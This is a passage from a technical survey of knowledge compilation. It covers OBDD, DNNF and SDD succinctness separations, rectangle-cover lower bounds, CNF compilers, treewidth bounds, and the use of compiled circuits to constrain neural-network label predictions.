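Parity is harder still for trees. Changing any one feature changes the class, so every path must test all n features and the tree has 2^n leaves. Bova (2015), in *Knowledge Compilation*, uses parity to compare OBDDs with CNFs. The OBDD has 2n + 1 nodes, counting its two leaves, while the CNF needs 2^(n−1) clauses. A clause that left out some variable x would exclude inputs in pairs that differ only in x, and one input of each pair is a model. So each clause must contain all n variables and excludes just one input. For 21 variables, the OBDD has 43 nodes and the CNF has 1,048,576 clauses. Other functions have CNFs of linear size but only exponential OBDDs, so the two forms are incomparable in succinctness.

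### The order of the variables

The size of an OBDD can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. For example, an OBDD for the constraint that x_i equals y_i for every i from 1 to n has 3n test nodes if the order is x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on. Each pair needs one node that tests x_i and two that test y_i, one for each value of x_i. A mismatch leads straight to the 0-leaf.

If all the x variables come first, the diagram must reach a different node for each of their 2^n combinations, because each combination requires different values of the y variables. The smallest OBDD for this order has 3 × 2^n − 3 test nodes. For n = 20, that is 3,145,725 nodes, compared with 60 for the good order.

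Fixing some variables of a function leaves a subfunction of the others. The width of an OBDD is the largest number of nodes on one level. Capelli and colleagues cite the general rule that, for a given variable order, the width of the smallest OBDD equals the largest number of different subfunctions left by fixing the first i variables, over all i. They apply this to the multiplexer, which uses a few address bits to select one of many data bits as its output. With 5 address bits and 32 data bits, testing the address first takes 31 + 32 = 63 nodes. Testing the data first takes more than four billion, because each of the 2^32 settings of the data leaves a different subfunction of the address.

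A decision tree can test features in a different order on each branch. For instance, its first few tests might determine which of the remaining features serve as the address of a multiplexer. Some small trees therefore have no small OBDD under any feature order, and trees and OBDDs are also incomparable.

A simple function that is hard for every variable order can be defined on an n × n grid of variables and a switch s. If s is 1, the function is true when some row contains only ones, and if s is 0, it is true when some column does. An FBDD tests s first, then reads the grid row by row if s is 1 and column by column if s is 0, which takes 2n² + 1 test nodes.

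An OBDD must use the same order in both cases. For even n, once it has read half the grid, more than n/2 rows or more than n/2 columns are partly read. If one row has been read completely and another not at all, every column is partly read. Otherwise, either no row is completely read, so all n²/2 read cells lie in partly read rows, or no row is completely unread, so all n²/2 unread cells do. Each partly read row contains fewer than n of these cells, so there are more than n/2 such rows. The OBDD must keep track of whether a 0 has appeared in each partly read row or column, so it has at least 2^(n/2) nodes. For n = 40 that is over a million, compared with 3,201 test nodes in the FBDD.

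The "hidden weighted bit" function has no small OBDD under any variable order, for a different reason. It outputs x_S, where S is the number of ones in the input. The input 10110 has three ones, so the output is x_3, which is 1. Halfway through the input, many of the variables already read could still turn out to be x_S, so an OBDD needs exponentially many nodes to keep track of their values.

A d-DNNF can instead use an OR gate with one branch for each possible S. The branch for S = 3 is a small OBDD that checks that exactly three variables are 1 and that x3 is one of them. No input satisfies two branches, so the gate is deterministic. All branches can use the same variable order, so the circuit is also structured. Capelli and colleagues report that the function also has an SDD of size proportional to n³. They prove that the function's TDDs, like its OBDDs, are exponentially large.

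### Rectangle covers

Counting subfunctions can be used to prove that a function has no small OBDD, because OBDDs read the variables in a fixed order. The AND gates of a DNNF can split the variables in many different ways, so proving that a function has no small DNNF takes another method. *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2016) introduced one based on rectangles.

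When the variables are divided into a left group and a right group, a set of inputs is a rectangle if combining the left part of any input in the set with the right part of any other always gives an input in the set. The parity of A, B, C and D is true when an odd number of them are 1. With A and B on the left, the four models with A = B and C ≠ D form a rectangle. The set of all eight models is not a rectangle, because combining the left part of 0001 with the right part of 0100 gives 0000, which has an even number of ones.

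The method turns any DNNF with two-input gates into a small collection of rectangles that together cover its models.

1. For each model, trace a *certificate* down from the output, following both inputs of every AND gate and one true input of every OR gate. Because of decomposability, the certificate is a tree in which no variable occurs twice.
2. Pick a gate g and take all models that have a certificate through g. For any two of them, cut both certificates at g and swap the parts below it. The results are again certificates, so these models form a rectangle that separates the variables below g from the rest.
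3. Choose g so that between a third and two thirds of all variables lie below it. To find such a gate, walk down from the output, always towards the input with more variables. One step can at most halve the number of variables, so the walk cannot jump over this range.
4. Record the rectangle, replace g by 0 and simplify the circuit. The only models this can remove are those in the rectangle.
5. Repeat until no models are left. If the remaining circuit contains too few variables for step 3, its models form one last rectangle.

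Every round removes at least one gate, so there are no more rectangles than gates. If covering a function's models takes at least N balanced rectangles, then every DNNF for that function has at least N gates. In a d-DNNF, each model has only one certificate, so the rectangles do not overlap. The parity circuit from the previous section gives two rectangles of four models each, one through P0 and one through P1.

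Rectangles come from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute a function when each knows only part of the input. Lower bounds from that field now apply directly to DNNFs. Beame and Liew (2015) had already used a version of this approach with a single division of the variables to prove exponential lower bounds for SDDs in *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting*.

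If a DNNF follows a vtree, all the rectangles can share one division, with the variables below any chosen vtree node on one side. This extends the variable-order example beyond OBDDs. Suppose a vtree separates all x variables from all y variables. The models of "x_i equals y_i for every i" are the pairs (a, a). A rectangle containing two different models (a, a) and (b, b) would also contain (a, b), which is not a model. The cover therefore needs 2^n rectangles, and every structured DNNF that follows such a vtree has at least 2^n gates.

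Requiring determinism can also make a circuit exponentially larger. The function (x1 ∧ y1) ∨ ... ∨ (xn ∧ yn) is a DNF with n terms, but Bova and colleagues prove that a deterministic circuit for it with the same kind of vtree has size at least 2^n − 1. This confirms a 2010 conjecture by Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche. They write the function as a matrix with a row for each setting of the x variables and a column for each setting of the y variables. The circuit gives disjoint rectangles, each of rank one, that add up to this matrix. Since the matrix has rank at least 2^n − 1, there must be at least that many rectangles.

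The grid function with the switch contains this DNF. Every vtree has a node with between a third and two thirds of the grid below it. Such a node splits at least n/3 rows or n/3 columns, and fixing s and all but two cells in each split row or column leaves terms of the form x_i ∧ y_i. So every structured d-DNNF for the grid function has size at least 2^(n/3) − 1. Its FBDD has only 2n² + 1 test nodes, so the increase in size comes entirely from having to follow a vtree.

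Bova and colleagues show that a d-DNNF, even without a vtree, may have to be exponentially larger than an equivalent DNNF in which only one OR gate is not deterministic. They use a function that Sauerhoff had studied. Let R be true if an n × n grid of variables has an odd number of rows in which the number of ones is divisible by 3, and let C be the same condition for columns. R and C each have an OBDD with about n² nodes, one reading the grid by rows and the other by columns, and joining them with an OR gate gives a small DNNF for R ∨ C. This gate is not deterministic because some inputs satisfy both R and C. Sauerhoff proved that covering the models of R ∨ C with disjoint balanced rectangles takes at least 2^(cn) rectangles for some constant c > 0, and every d-DNNF for R ∨ C is at least that large.

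### Small CNFs with only large DNNFs

Constraints usually arrive as CNFs, so the most important comparison for compilation is between CNFs and DNNFs. Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* that converting a CNF to a DNNF can increase its size exponentially. They used formulas built from graphs, where each vertex is a variable and each edge between x and y becomes the clause x ∨ y.

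The graphs are expanders, which have few edges but no bottlenecks. For some fixed c > 0, every set S of at most half the vertices has at least c|S| neighbours outside S. If each vertex has three edges, a formula with n variables has only 1.5n clauses of two literals each.

Rectangles give the easiest explanation of why these CNFs have no small DNNF. For any balanced rectangle of models, many clauses have one variable in each group because the graph is an expander. We can pick k of these clauses that share no variables, where k is proportional to n. Let x ∨ y be one of the k clauses. If one input in the rectangle had x = 0 and another had y = 0, combining them would give an input with both at 0, which violates the clause. So either x is 1 throughout the rectangle or y is. Together, the k clauses force k different variables to be 1.

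Forcing a variable x to 1 rules out at least a ninth of the models. Any model with x = 1 can be turned into one with x = 0 by setting x to 0 and its three neighbours to 1. At most eight models turn into the same one, since they differ only in those neighbours, so at most 8/9 of the models have x = 1. Repeating this argument for k forced variables shows that a rectangle contains at most (8/9)^k of all models, so covering them takes at least (9/8)^k rectangles.

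This guarantee is weak for small formulas. The 2014 proof gives k ≥ cn/18, so with c = 0.2 a formula needs 9,000 variables to guarantee k ≥ 100, and the bound (9/8)^100 is only about 130,000. With 90,000 variables, the bound is about 10^51.

*On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs* (Bova and Slivovsky, 2014) introduced the expander formulas and proved that their OBDDs have exponential size, even though each variable occurs in only three clauses. If every variable in a formula occurs just once, a polynomial-size OBDD always exists.

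The 2016 rectangle method gives another example, a CNF based on work by Jukna and Schnitger. The CNF's variables represent the possible edges between n points. Each clause forbids one triangle from a chosen list of about n² triangles by requiring at least one of its three edges to be missing. The CNF has size proportional to n², while every equivalent DNNF has size at least 2^(cn²) for some constant c > 0.

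Negating an expander CNF gives a DNF with two literals in each term, which is already a small DNNF. So a DNNF can be exponentially smaller than any DNNF for its negation. For example, a bank may have a small DNNF for "the loan is granted" even though no small DNNF exists for "the loan is refused".

### An argument about every possible form

An older argument covers far more forms but depends on an unproved assumption. It applies to any form, including those not yet invented, in which a program can test in polynomial time whether a compiled formula implies a given clause. *Hard Functions in Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet, 2022) credits the result to Selman and Kautz in the 1990s.

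Suppose every CNF had a polynomial-size equivalent in such a form. Over n variables, there are 8 × C(n, 3) possible clauses with three literals on different variables, or about 1.3 million for n = 100. Give each clause K its own switch variable s_K, and let Σ be the CNF that contains the clause ¬s_K ∨ K for every K. Turning on some of the switches imposes exactly the corresponding clauses.

A formula F made up of clauses from the list is inconsistent exactly when Σ implies the clause "at least one of F's switches is off". A single compiled version of Σ would therefore be enough to check any such formula over n variables for consistency in polynomial time.

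This would put every problem in NP into P/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time given one polynomial-size piece of advice for each input length. Here, the advice would be the compiled Σ. Darwiche and Marquis explain that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes that extends NP, would then collapse to its second level, which researchers consider very unlikely. Even so, this wouldn't prove that P = NP, because compiling Σ might take exponential time.

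In 2002, this argument was the only evidence Darwiche and Marquis had that some CNFs lack small DNNFs. The expander proof requires no assumption, gives specific formulas, and shows exponential growth, whereas the older argument only rules out polynomial growth. However, the expander proof applies only to DNNFs and their special cases. The expander CNFs list all their prime implicates, so a program can quickly test whether they imply a clause without compiling them. Parity, by contrast, has an exponentially long list of prime implicates but a tiny OBDD.

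### How much do decomposable AND gates save?

When each path can choose its own variable order, adding AND gates reduces size relatively little, because every Decision-DNNF (an FBDD with AND gates) has an equivalent FBDD of at most quasi-polynomial size. *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF* (Calí and Razgon, 2025) showed that AND gates can reduce size much more when the order is fixed, since some functions have OBDDs with AND gates that are exponentially smaller than any ordinary OBDD. Other functions have FBDDs that are exponentially smaller than their OBDDs with AND gates, because an FBDD's order can vary between paths.

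Calí and Razgon conclude that looking for independent parts of the formula is well worth the time for programs that count models by branching on variables in a fixed order.

Adding AND gates to OBDDs makes them harder to combine. Conjoining two ordinary OBDDs with the same variable order gives an OBDD no larger than the product of their sizes, but this bound fails for OBDDs with AND gates. For example, suppose an n × n grid of variables has a clause x ∨ y for each pair of neighbours. The clauses for horizontal pairs have a linear-size OBDD with AND gates because the rows are independent. The clauses for vertical pairs also have one, with the same variable order. Conjoining the two sets of clauses connects the whole grid, and then even a DNNF must be exponentially large.

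The required size also depends on how evenly the AND gates divide the variables. *Decision DNNFs with imbalanced conjunction cannot efficiently represent CNFs of bounded width* (Razgon, 2025) covers circuits in which at most one input of each AND gate may contain more than n^α of the n variables, for a fixed α between 0 and 1. With 10,000 variables and α = 1/2, for example, all but one of a gate's inputs are limited to 100 variables each.

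Razgon considers CNFs of treewidth k, where treewidth measures how densely the clauses connect the variables. Every such CNF has an ordinary Decision-DNNF of size at most f(k) times a fixed power of n. Under the restriction, some of these CNFs need size at least n^(c(1−α)√k) for some constant c > 0, so the exponent of n grows with k. Much of the benefit of AND gates therefore comes from those that separate two large groups of variables. Razgon leaves open whether the same holds for DNNFs in general.

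### Comparisons along a vtree

Capelli and colleagues proved in 2026 that an OBDD is essentially a TDD whose vtree is a single line, and that converting an OBDD to this form at most triples its size. With other vtrees, some CNFs have polynomial-size TDDs even though their OBDDs need at least n^(c log n) nodes. This gap is only quasi-polynomial, and it is unknown whether an exponential one exists.

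Every TDD can also be converted into an equivalent SDD whose size is at most proportional to the square of the TDD's size, but the SDD may need a different vtree. For one particular vtree, the multiplexer with n data bits has a TDD of size proportional to n, while every SDD has size at least 2^n. The conversion does not produce a canonical SDD, and how TDDs compare with canonical SDDs is still an open question.

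Structured d-DNNFs are strictly more succinct than SDDs. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* proved this with functions that have small structured d-DNNFs but whose negations don't. Such a function can't have a small SDD, because negating the SDD would give a small structured d-DNNF for the negation.

*Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* examines whether this extra succinctness also shortens proofs that a CNF is inconsistent, where each line of the proof is a circuit. Proofs with SDDs or structured d-DNNFs can be shorter than proofs with OBDDs, but nobody knows whether structured d-DNNFs ever allow shorter proofs than SDDs.

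Some DNFs have no polynomial-size d-DNNF unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. In *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation*, Bova and Szeider (2017) described proving this unconditionally as the last open problem about the relative succinctness of the forms in the 2002 comparison. They did prove the weaker result that some DNFs have no polynomial-size structured d-DNNF. The grid function with the switch is another example of such a DNF, with only 2n terms. It can't settle the general question, because its small FBDD is already a d-DNNF.

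## How are constraints compiled into circuits, and what decides their size?

Some short CNFs can only be compiled into very large circuits, but many that arise in practice have small ones, which the compiler has to find. Top-down compilers start with the whole formula and break it into smaller formulas by fixing the values of variables. Bottom-up compilers build a small diagram for each clause and combine the diagrams until they cover the whole formula.

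### Taking a formula apart

Two widely used top-down compilers are c2d, which Darwiche published in 2004, and D4, which Lagniez and Marquis published in 2017. Darwiche (2002), in *A Compiler for Deterministic, Decomposable Negation Normal Form*, had already described the scheme they follow:

1. Pick a variable and simplify the clauses twice, once with the variable at 1 and once with it at 0. If a clause shrinks to a single literal, that literal must be true, so fix it as well and simplify again. This is unit propagation.
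2. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, compile each group separately.
3. Store every result together with the clauses it came from, and reuse it when the same clauses turn up again.
4. Write an OR gate for each choice of a variable's value and an AND gate for each split into groups.

Suppose a car maker offers a sport package (s), red paint (r), a black roof (b), a camera (c), a lane assistant (l) and parking sensors (p), and has five rules:

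- ¬s ∨ r ∨ b: a car with the sport package has red paint or a black roof
- s ∨ c: a car without the sport package has a camera
- c ∨ l, c ∨ p and l ∨ p: every car has at least two of the camera, the lane assistant and the parking sensors

The compiler branches on s first. If s is 1, the second rule holds and the first shrinks to r ∨ b. This clause shares no variables with the last three rules, so the formula splits into two independent parts. The compiler rewrites r ∨ b as r ∨ (¬r ∧ b), which is deterministic. In the other part, it branches on c. If c is 1, only l ∨ p is left, and the compiler stores the circuit for it as N. If c is 0, unit propagation sets both l and p to 1.

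If s is 0, the first rule holds and the second forces c to be 1. That satisfies two more rules and leaves l ∨ p. The compiler finds this clause in its cache and connects to N instead of building it again. The result looks like this:

```
OR
|-- AND: s
|   |-- OR: r, or (not r AND b)
|   |-- OR
|       |-- AND: c, [N]
|       |-- AND: not c, l, p
|-- AND: not s, c, [N]

[N] = OR: l, or (not l AND p)
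```

The circuit has 23 connections, compared with 16 for the CNF. It is a Decision-DNNF because every OR gate tests one variable. Counting from the bottom up gives 3 × 4 = 12 cars with the sport package. Without it, 3 ways to satisfy N and 4 combinations of paint and roof give another 12, so the maker can sell 24 of the 64 combinations.

Darwiche thought caching was probably the most important technique in his compiler. An earlier version stored results under the values of the variables fixed so far. In the car example, that version could compile l ∨ p twice, once for "s = 1 and c = 1" and once for "s = 0". The 2002 compiler compares the remaining clauses, which are the same in both cases, so it compiles l ∨ p once and reuses the result.

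The order in which the compiler picks variables also affects the circuit's size. Before it starts, the compiler arranges the clauses in a binary tree by repeatedly splitting them into two groups of similar size that share few variables. It then branches only on variables that both groups share, until none are left. In the example, the first rule shares only s with the others, so s is a good variable to branch on first. The splitting algorithm makes random choices, so two runs on the same CNF can produce circuits of different sizes.

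Darwiche tested the compiler on sets of 100 formulas, using a 1 GHz computer. Random CNFs with 200 variables and 860 three-literal clauses took 37 seconds to compile on average. Their circuits had about 19,000 connections and represented an average of 1.6 billion models. Graph-colouring problems with 600 variables and 2,237 clauses took almost 11 minutes and gave circuits with about 47,000 connections. After a colouring problem was compiled, queries such as counting the solutions that give a node a certain colour took less than a second. The compiler also solved several planning problems within minutes, but failed on others after a few hours.

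### Building up from small diagrams

A bottom-up compiler builds an OBDD or SDD for each clause, all with the same variable order or vtree, and conjoins them one after another. This requires a form that allows two diagrams to be conjoined efficiently. The compiler can also handle formulas that aren't in CNF by building diagrams for their parts and combining them with AND, OR and NOT, following the structure of the formula.

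The intermediate diagrams can be far larger than the final one. Darwiche gave CUDD, a widely used OBDD package, a random formula with 50 variables and 218 clauses. CUDD ran for about 20 minutes and built more than two million nodes, but the final OBDD had 82. His own compiler took about a second on average for formulas of this kind. However, he had CUDD conjoin the clauses in the order they appeared in the file, and he notes that more sophisticated methods exist.

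Another of his experiments suggests why the intermediate diagrams were so large. He compiled random formulas with 50 variables and between 0.5 and 3.5 clauses per variable. The circuits were largest at about 1.8 clauses per variable and shrank beyond that, because extra clauses leave fewer models to represent. A bottom-up compiler that adds clauses until it reaches 218, or 4.4 per variable, has to pass through the ratios where circuits are largest. A top-down compiler always works with all the clauses, so it can drop impossible combinations early.

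### Treewidth

Adding clauses to a formula can make its circuit smaller, so the formula's length is a poor predictor of circuit size. The way the clauses connect the variables is a better predictor, and treewidth measures this.

Draw a graph with a node for each variable, and join two variables with an edge if they occur in the same clause. For the car maker's rules, this gives a triangle of s, r and b, another triangle of c, l and p, and an edge between s and c. A *tree decomposition* is a tree whose nodes are sets of variables, called bags, with three properties:

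- every variable is in at least one bag
- the two ends of every edge appear together in some bag
- the bags that contain a given variable form a connected part of the tree

The bags {s, r, b}, {s, c} and {c, l, p}, joined in this order, form a tree decomposition of the car rules. Its width, the size of the largest bag minus one, is 2. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. A chain of rules of any length, each linking one option to the next, has treewidth 1, while an n × n grid has treewidth n.

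*A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) cites the standard bound that a CNF with n variables and treewidth k has an SDD of size at most proportional to n × 2^k. Bounds of this kind use the fact that fixing all the variables in a bag of the tree decomposition splits the formula into parts that share no variables. A bag has at most k + 1 variables, and therefore at most 2^(k+1) settings. A compiler working along the tree handles at most that many versions of the subproblem below each bag, and the cache stores each version once.

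For 1,000 variables and treewidth 5, n × 2^k is 32,000. Doubling the number of variables at the same treewidth doubles this figure, but raising the treewidth to 40 with 1,000 variables makes it about 10^15. The expander CNFs from the previous section are short, but their treewidth grows in proportion to the number of variables, so the bound is exponential for them, and they do require circuits of exponential size.

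A formula with large treewidth can still have a small circuit. A CNF that requires each pair among 1,000 variables to be equal connects every variable with every other, so its treewidth is 999. But it has only two models, and an OBDD for it needs only 1,999 test nodes. Darwiche found that most formulas of practical interest are too densely connected for a compiler that uses only the connections between variables. His compiler could handle many of them because unit propagation and the improved cache also exploit what the clauses require.

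### Parity, cardinality and other constraints

A single clause with 100 literals is trivial to compile, but it connects all 100 variables to each other and gives the graph a treewidth of 99. The *incidence graph* avoids this problem. It has a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable occurs in a constraint. The long clause becomes a star with the clause in the middle, and its treewidth is 1. A program can compile any CNF into a structured d-DNNF in time 2^(ck) multiplied by a polynomial, where k is the treewidth of the incidence graph and c is a constant.

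*Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) proves the same result for many constraints that aren't clauses. This is useful because some constraints, such as parity, are exponentially long when written as clauses.

Their theorem depends on how many states a constraint can be in after some of its variables have received values. These states are the subfunctions that determine the width of an OBDD. Parity has two, one for an odd and one for an even number of ones so far. A clause also has two, since it is either already true or still needs one of its remaining literals. "At least three of these ten options" has four, since the customer may still need three, two, one or none. The table gives the number of states when the variables receive values in any fixed order.

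| Constraint on n variables | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Clause | 2 |
| Parity | 2 |
| The sum has a given remainder when divided by m | m |
| At least t variables are 1 | at most proportional to the smaller of t and n − t |
| Weighted sum reaches a threshold, with whole-number weights whose absolute values add up to W | at most 2W + 1 |
| Any constraint on j variables | at most 2^j |

If every constraint has at most w states, for some fixed w, compilation again takes time 2^(ck) multiplied by a polynomial, but c now depends on w. The proof shows how such a compiler could work:

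1. Build a small structured DNNF for each constraint, following a vtree taken from the tree decomposition.
2. Translate these circuits into one CNF. Each gate gets a new variable and a few clauses that tie the variable to the gate's inputs. Because each circuit is narrow, the treewidth grows only by a factor that depends on w.
3. Compile the CNF, then remove the new variables by replacing their literals with 1.

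Removing variables in this way can destroy determinism, but it does not here because the original variables determine the values of the new ones.

De Colnet and colleagues note that the exponent hides large constants. They also describe an algorithm that counts models without building a circuit. For constraints such as parity, modulo and cardinality, it needs at most about w^(2k) steps for each constraint and variable, where w counts the states in a slightly different way. With parity constraints and treewidth 5, that is about a thousand steps.

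Small treewidth does not guarantee a small circuit if the individual constraints have many states. The same paper gives a set of constraints whose models are the ordered lists of k different nodes, all joined to each other, in a graph. The incidence treewidth is at most proportional to k, and some of the constraints have a number of states proportional to nk, where n is the number of nodes. If every pair of nodes is joined, every DNNF for these constraints has size at least (n/k)^(ck) for some constant c > 0. So the exponent of n has to grow with k, which the theorem rules out for constraints with a fixed number of states.

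### Constraint types that always compile

A bound on treewidth restricts how constraints share variables. In *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages*, Berkholz, Mengel and Wilhelm (2026) instead restrict the types of constraint and allow them to be combined in any way. They ask which types guarantee that every combination has a small circuit.

For yes/no variables, the list contains only x = y, x ≠ y, x = 0, x = 1, and ANDs of these. Any combination of them compiles into an OBDD in polynomial time. If we link two variables whenever a constraint makes them equal or different, fixing one variable determines every other variable in its connected group, so each group has at most two models. The OBDD checks one group after another and needs at most two nodes per variable.

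For any other set of constraint types, some combinations require a DNNF of exponential size. This holds even if the set contains only one simple type, such as the rule "option x requires option y", which nearly every configurator uses. The same is true of parity constraints on three variables, even though systems of parity constraints are easy to check for consistency directly.

The general result also covers variables with more than two values, such as the colour of a car. Pick two variables x and y of a constraint and draw a table with a row for each value of x and a column for each value of y. In each cell, write which values of the remaining variables the constraint allows. The test has two parts:

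- The non-empty cells must form rectangular blocks that have no rows or columns in common. Equivalently, no two rows and two columns may cross in exactly one empty cell and three non-empty ones.
- Within each block, the variables must split into two independent groups, one containing x and the other y.

The rule "x requires y" fails the first part because only the cell for x = 1 and y = 0 is empty. Parity on x, y and z passes the first part, since all four cells form one block, but fails the second because z depends on both x and y. Equality passes both parts. The test must succeed for every pair of variables in every constraint that a user could define by combining constraints of the given types and hiding some variables.

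If it does, a program can build a free decision diagram, the many-valued version of an FBDD, in polynomial time. If the same split works for all blocks of a table, the program can use a fixed variable order. Berkholz and colleagues show that the two conditions differ, using a constraint on four variables x, y, u and v. Their values must all come from {a, b} or all from {c, d}. In the first case x must equal u and y must equal v, while in the second x must equal v and y must equal u. Combinations of this constraint always have small free diagrams, but for some of them every structured DNNF is exponentially large. The two conditions are equivalent for yes/no variables.

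These results describe the worst combination of constraints, so a constraint type that fails the test can still produce a small circuit in a particular arrangement. For example, if the "requires" rules form a tree, their treewidth is 1 and the circuit stays small.

### Rules about all objects

First-order logic can express a rule about every object or every pair of objects, such as "every user has at least one contact", in one short sentence. To compile the rule, a program first chooses the number of objects, n, and writes the rule out for all of them, with a separate yes/no variable for each pair. The number of variables grows with n², although the sentence stays the same.

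Meng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic*, studied sentences that use only two variables, x and y, to refer to objects. Some of these sentences have no small circuits. For example, "every x has a y with P(x, y), and every y has an x with P(x, y)" requires a DNNF of size exponential in n.

They also wrote a top-down compiler that uses the sentence itself. It first chooses all the properties of each object and then all the relations between each pair, rather than fixing one yes/no variable at a time. Before each step it checks whether the choices so far can still lead to a model. For a fixed sentence this check is fast, because it depends only on the number of objects of each kind. Two partial models share a circuit if the same objects still lack a required partner and the same choices remain open.

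Suppose four people must each have at least one contact. The compiler has already decided all pairs except 2–4 and 3–4. In one partial model, the contacts so far are 1–2 and 2–3, and in another they are 1–2 and 1–3. In both, only person 4 still needs a contact, so the same circuit works for both.

Meng and colleagues compared their compiler with c2d, D4 and the newer Bella, which all took the written-out CNF as input. They started with four objects and added more until a run took over 30 minutes or reached 20 objects, or 10 for some families of sentences. The table shows the number of connections in their own compiler's circuits. The growth factor is the size of the largest circuit in each row divided by the size of the circuit for one object fewer.

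| Rule | 4 objects | 8 objects | 12 objects | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object has one of two colours, and only different colours may be linked | 214 | 4,818 | 106,958 | 2.2 |
| Each object has a link | 116 | 5,408 | 149,876 | 2.2 |
| Each object is in a set D or has a link to one that is | 332 | 54,608 | 7,563,420 | 3.3 |
| Each object has a partner in both directions of P | 1,162 | 770,510 | 323,313,050 | 4.4 |
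| Four colours and two kinds of link; each object needs both kinds | 951 | 63,449,474 | over the limit | 17.1 |

The growth factors are close to the number of situations a single object can be in. In the first row, an object has one of two colours, and in the second, it either has a link or still needs one. In the third row, there are three situations: an object is in D, outside D with a suitable link, or outside D without one. The fourth row has two requirements that can each be open or satisfied, giving four situations. In the last row, four colours combine with two such requirements to give sixteen. If the compiler has to distinguish s situations for each of n objects, the circuit grows roughly as s^n. The states of a constraint affect circuit size in the same way, except that here the number of states grows with n.

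Circuit size also depends on the compiler. For the rule that each of 15 objects has a link, the new compiler produced a circuit with 1.6 million connections in under two seconds. D4 produced 12.4 million connections in 20 seconds, and c2d produced 138 million in 500 seconds. With one more object, c2d ran out of time. All three circuits represent the same function, so c2d's was at least 87 times larger than necessary.

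The new compiler did not always produce the smaller circuit. In a variant of the last rule, links have a direction and the two directions of a link are independent, but the compiler still chooses both at once. For ten objects, its circuit had 562 million connections, while c2d split the problem into independent parts and produced a circuit with 8.7 million.

Meng and colleagues also converted their circuits into OBDDs and compared them with OBDDs from CUDD, which can reorder variables during compilation. For the rule about partners in both directions with 12 objects, CUDD's OBDD had 0.7% as many nodes as theirs and took 7% of the time. For the rule about the set D, CUDD, again with reordering, took 130 times as long as their method and reached only 11 objects instead of 15. A good variable order can therefore matter more than whether a compiler works top-down or bottom-up.

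### Constraints on the labels of a neural network

A neural network that labels images usually computes one probability per label, so it can label an image "dog" but not "animal". Compiling the rules about labels into a d-DNNF lets us compute the probability that the network's output obeys them. This probability is the weighted count from an earlier section, with the network's probabilities as the weights.

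Take the labels animal (a), dog (d) and cat (c), and the rules that dogs and cats are animals and that nothing is both a dog and a cat. A circuit for these rules is

(a ∧ (¬d ∨ (d ∧ ¬c))) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬c).

Suppose that for some image the network gives a probability of 0.45 to "animal", 0.7 to "dog" and 0.2 to "cat". Treating the labels as independent, the circuit gives

0.45 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) + 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.387 + 0.132 = 0.519.

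So nearly half of the probability falls on impossible combinations. The most probable combination is "dog" without "animal", at 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.308. The program also outputs this combination if it accepts every label with a probability above one half.

Ledaguenel and colleagues describe several ways to use the circuit. One is the *semantic loss*, a training penalty that increases as the probability of obeying the rules falls. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.66 for this image. The circuit consists only of additions and multiplications, so the training algorithm can calculate how each of the network's probabilities affects the penalty. The image doesn't need a human label, so the method is useful when labelled data are scarce. The penalty discourages violations, but the trained network may still produce some.

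*Conditioning* sets the probability of every impossible combination to zero and divides the others by their total, 0.519. "Animal and dog" then has a probability of 0.252 / 0.519, or about 49%, and becomes the most probable output. A program can condition during both training and prediction, or only during prediction. Finding the most probable combination that obeys the rules takes polynomial time even on a DNNF without determinism, whereas calculating the total probability requires a d-DNNF.

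Training evaluates the circuit for every image, so a larger circuit makes training slower. Ledaguenel and colleagues criticise the field for testing mostly on toy problems, such as ten mutually exclusive classes or paths in a 4 × 4 grid. By comparison, the image collection ImageNet has 1,000 classes, or 1,860 with their parent categories, and iNaturalist has 5,089 species.

Large numbers of labels can still be manageable if the rules have the right structure. A hierarchy in which each label has one parent is a tree, so its treewidth is 1. The rule that at most one of 1,000 classes applies has a treewidth of 999 when written as clauses, because the clauses connect every pair of classes. Compiled as a single constraint, the same rule fits in an OBDD with 1,999 test nodes, because the OBDD only has to track whether a class has already occurred.

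Other rules have no small circuit. A matching constraint allows each person to be in at most one pair, as when a network predicts who is dancing with whom. Ledaguenel and colleagues show that some constraints of this kind have no polynomial-size DNNF. Matching algorithms can still find the most probable valid output in polynomial time, so a program that needs only this output should use one of them instead of compiling.

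More complex background knowledge often comes as an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they can be related. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies to Probabilistic Circuits* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) compiles ontologies into smooth d-DNNFs. In its example, a network reads biographies of musicians and predicts who influenced whom. In the ontology, nothing is both an artist and a record label, and only artists can influence artists.

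Given a sentence about the bands Fugazi and The Smiths and the record label Dischord Records, the network assigns a probability of 0.34 that Dischord Records influenced The Smiths. Since Dischord Records is known to be a record label, the prediction is consistent with the ontology only if there was no such influence. The circuit therefore gives a probability of 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 that the extracted information is consistent.

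Lazzari and colleagues use the same circuit for three purposes. They draw random models from it to produce artificial training data that respect the ontology. They run it on a graphics processor to check large numbers of statements for consistency, up to a thousand times faster than existing ontology reasoners. They also use it to constrain a neural classifier, either through the semantic loss or through a final layer that allows only consistent outputs. Both kinds of classifier were more reliably consistent than ordinary neural networks, and their performance was competitive or better. The semantic loss may still be preferable when the ontology is imprecise, because the final layer would also enforce the ontology's mistakes.

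## What does it cost to turn a trained classifier into a tractable form?

Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks usually predict better than a single decision tree but are much harder to check. A bank that has trained such a model can try to translate it into a decision tree or a tractable circuit that computes the same function, and then check that instead.

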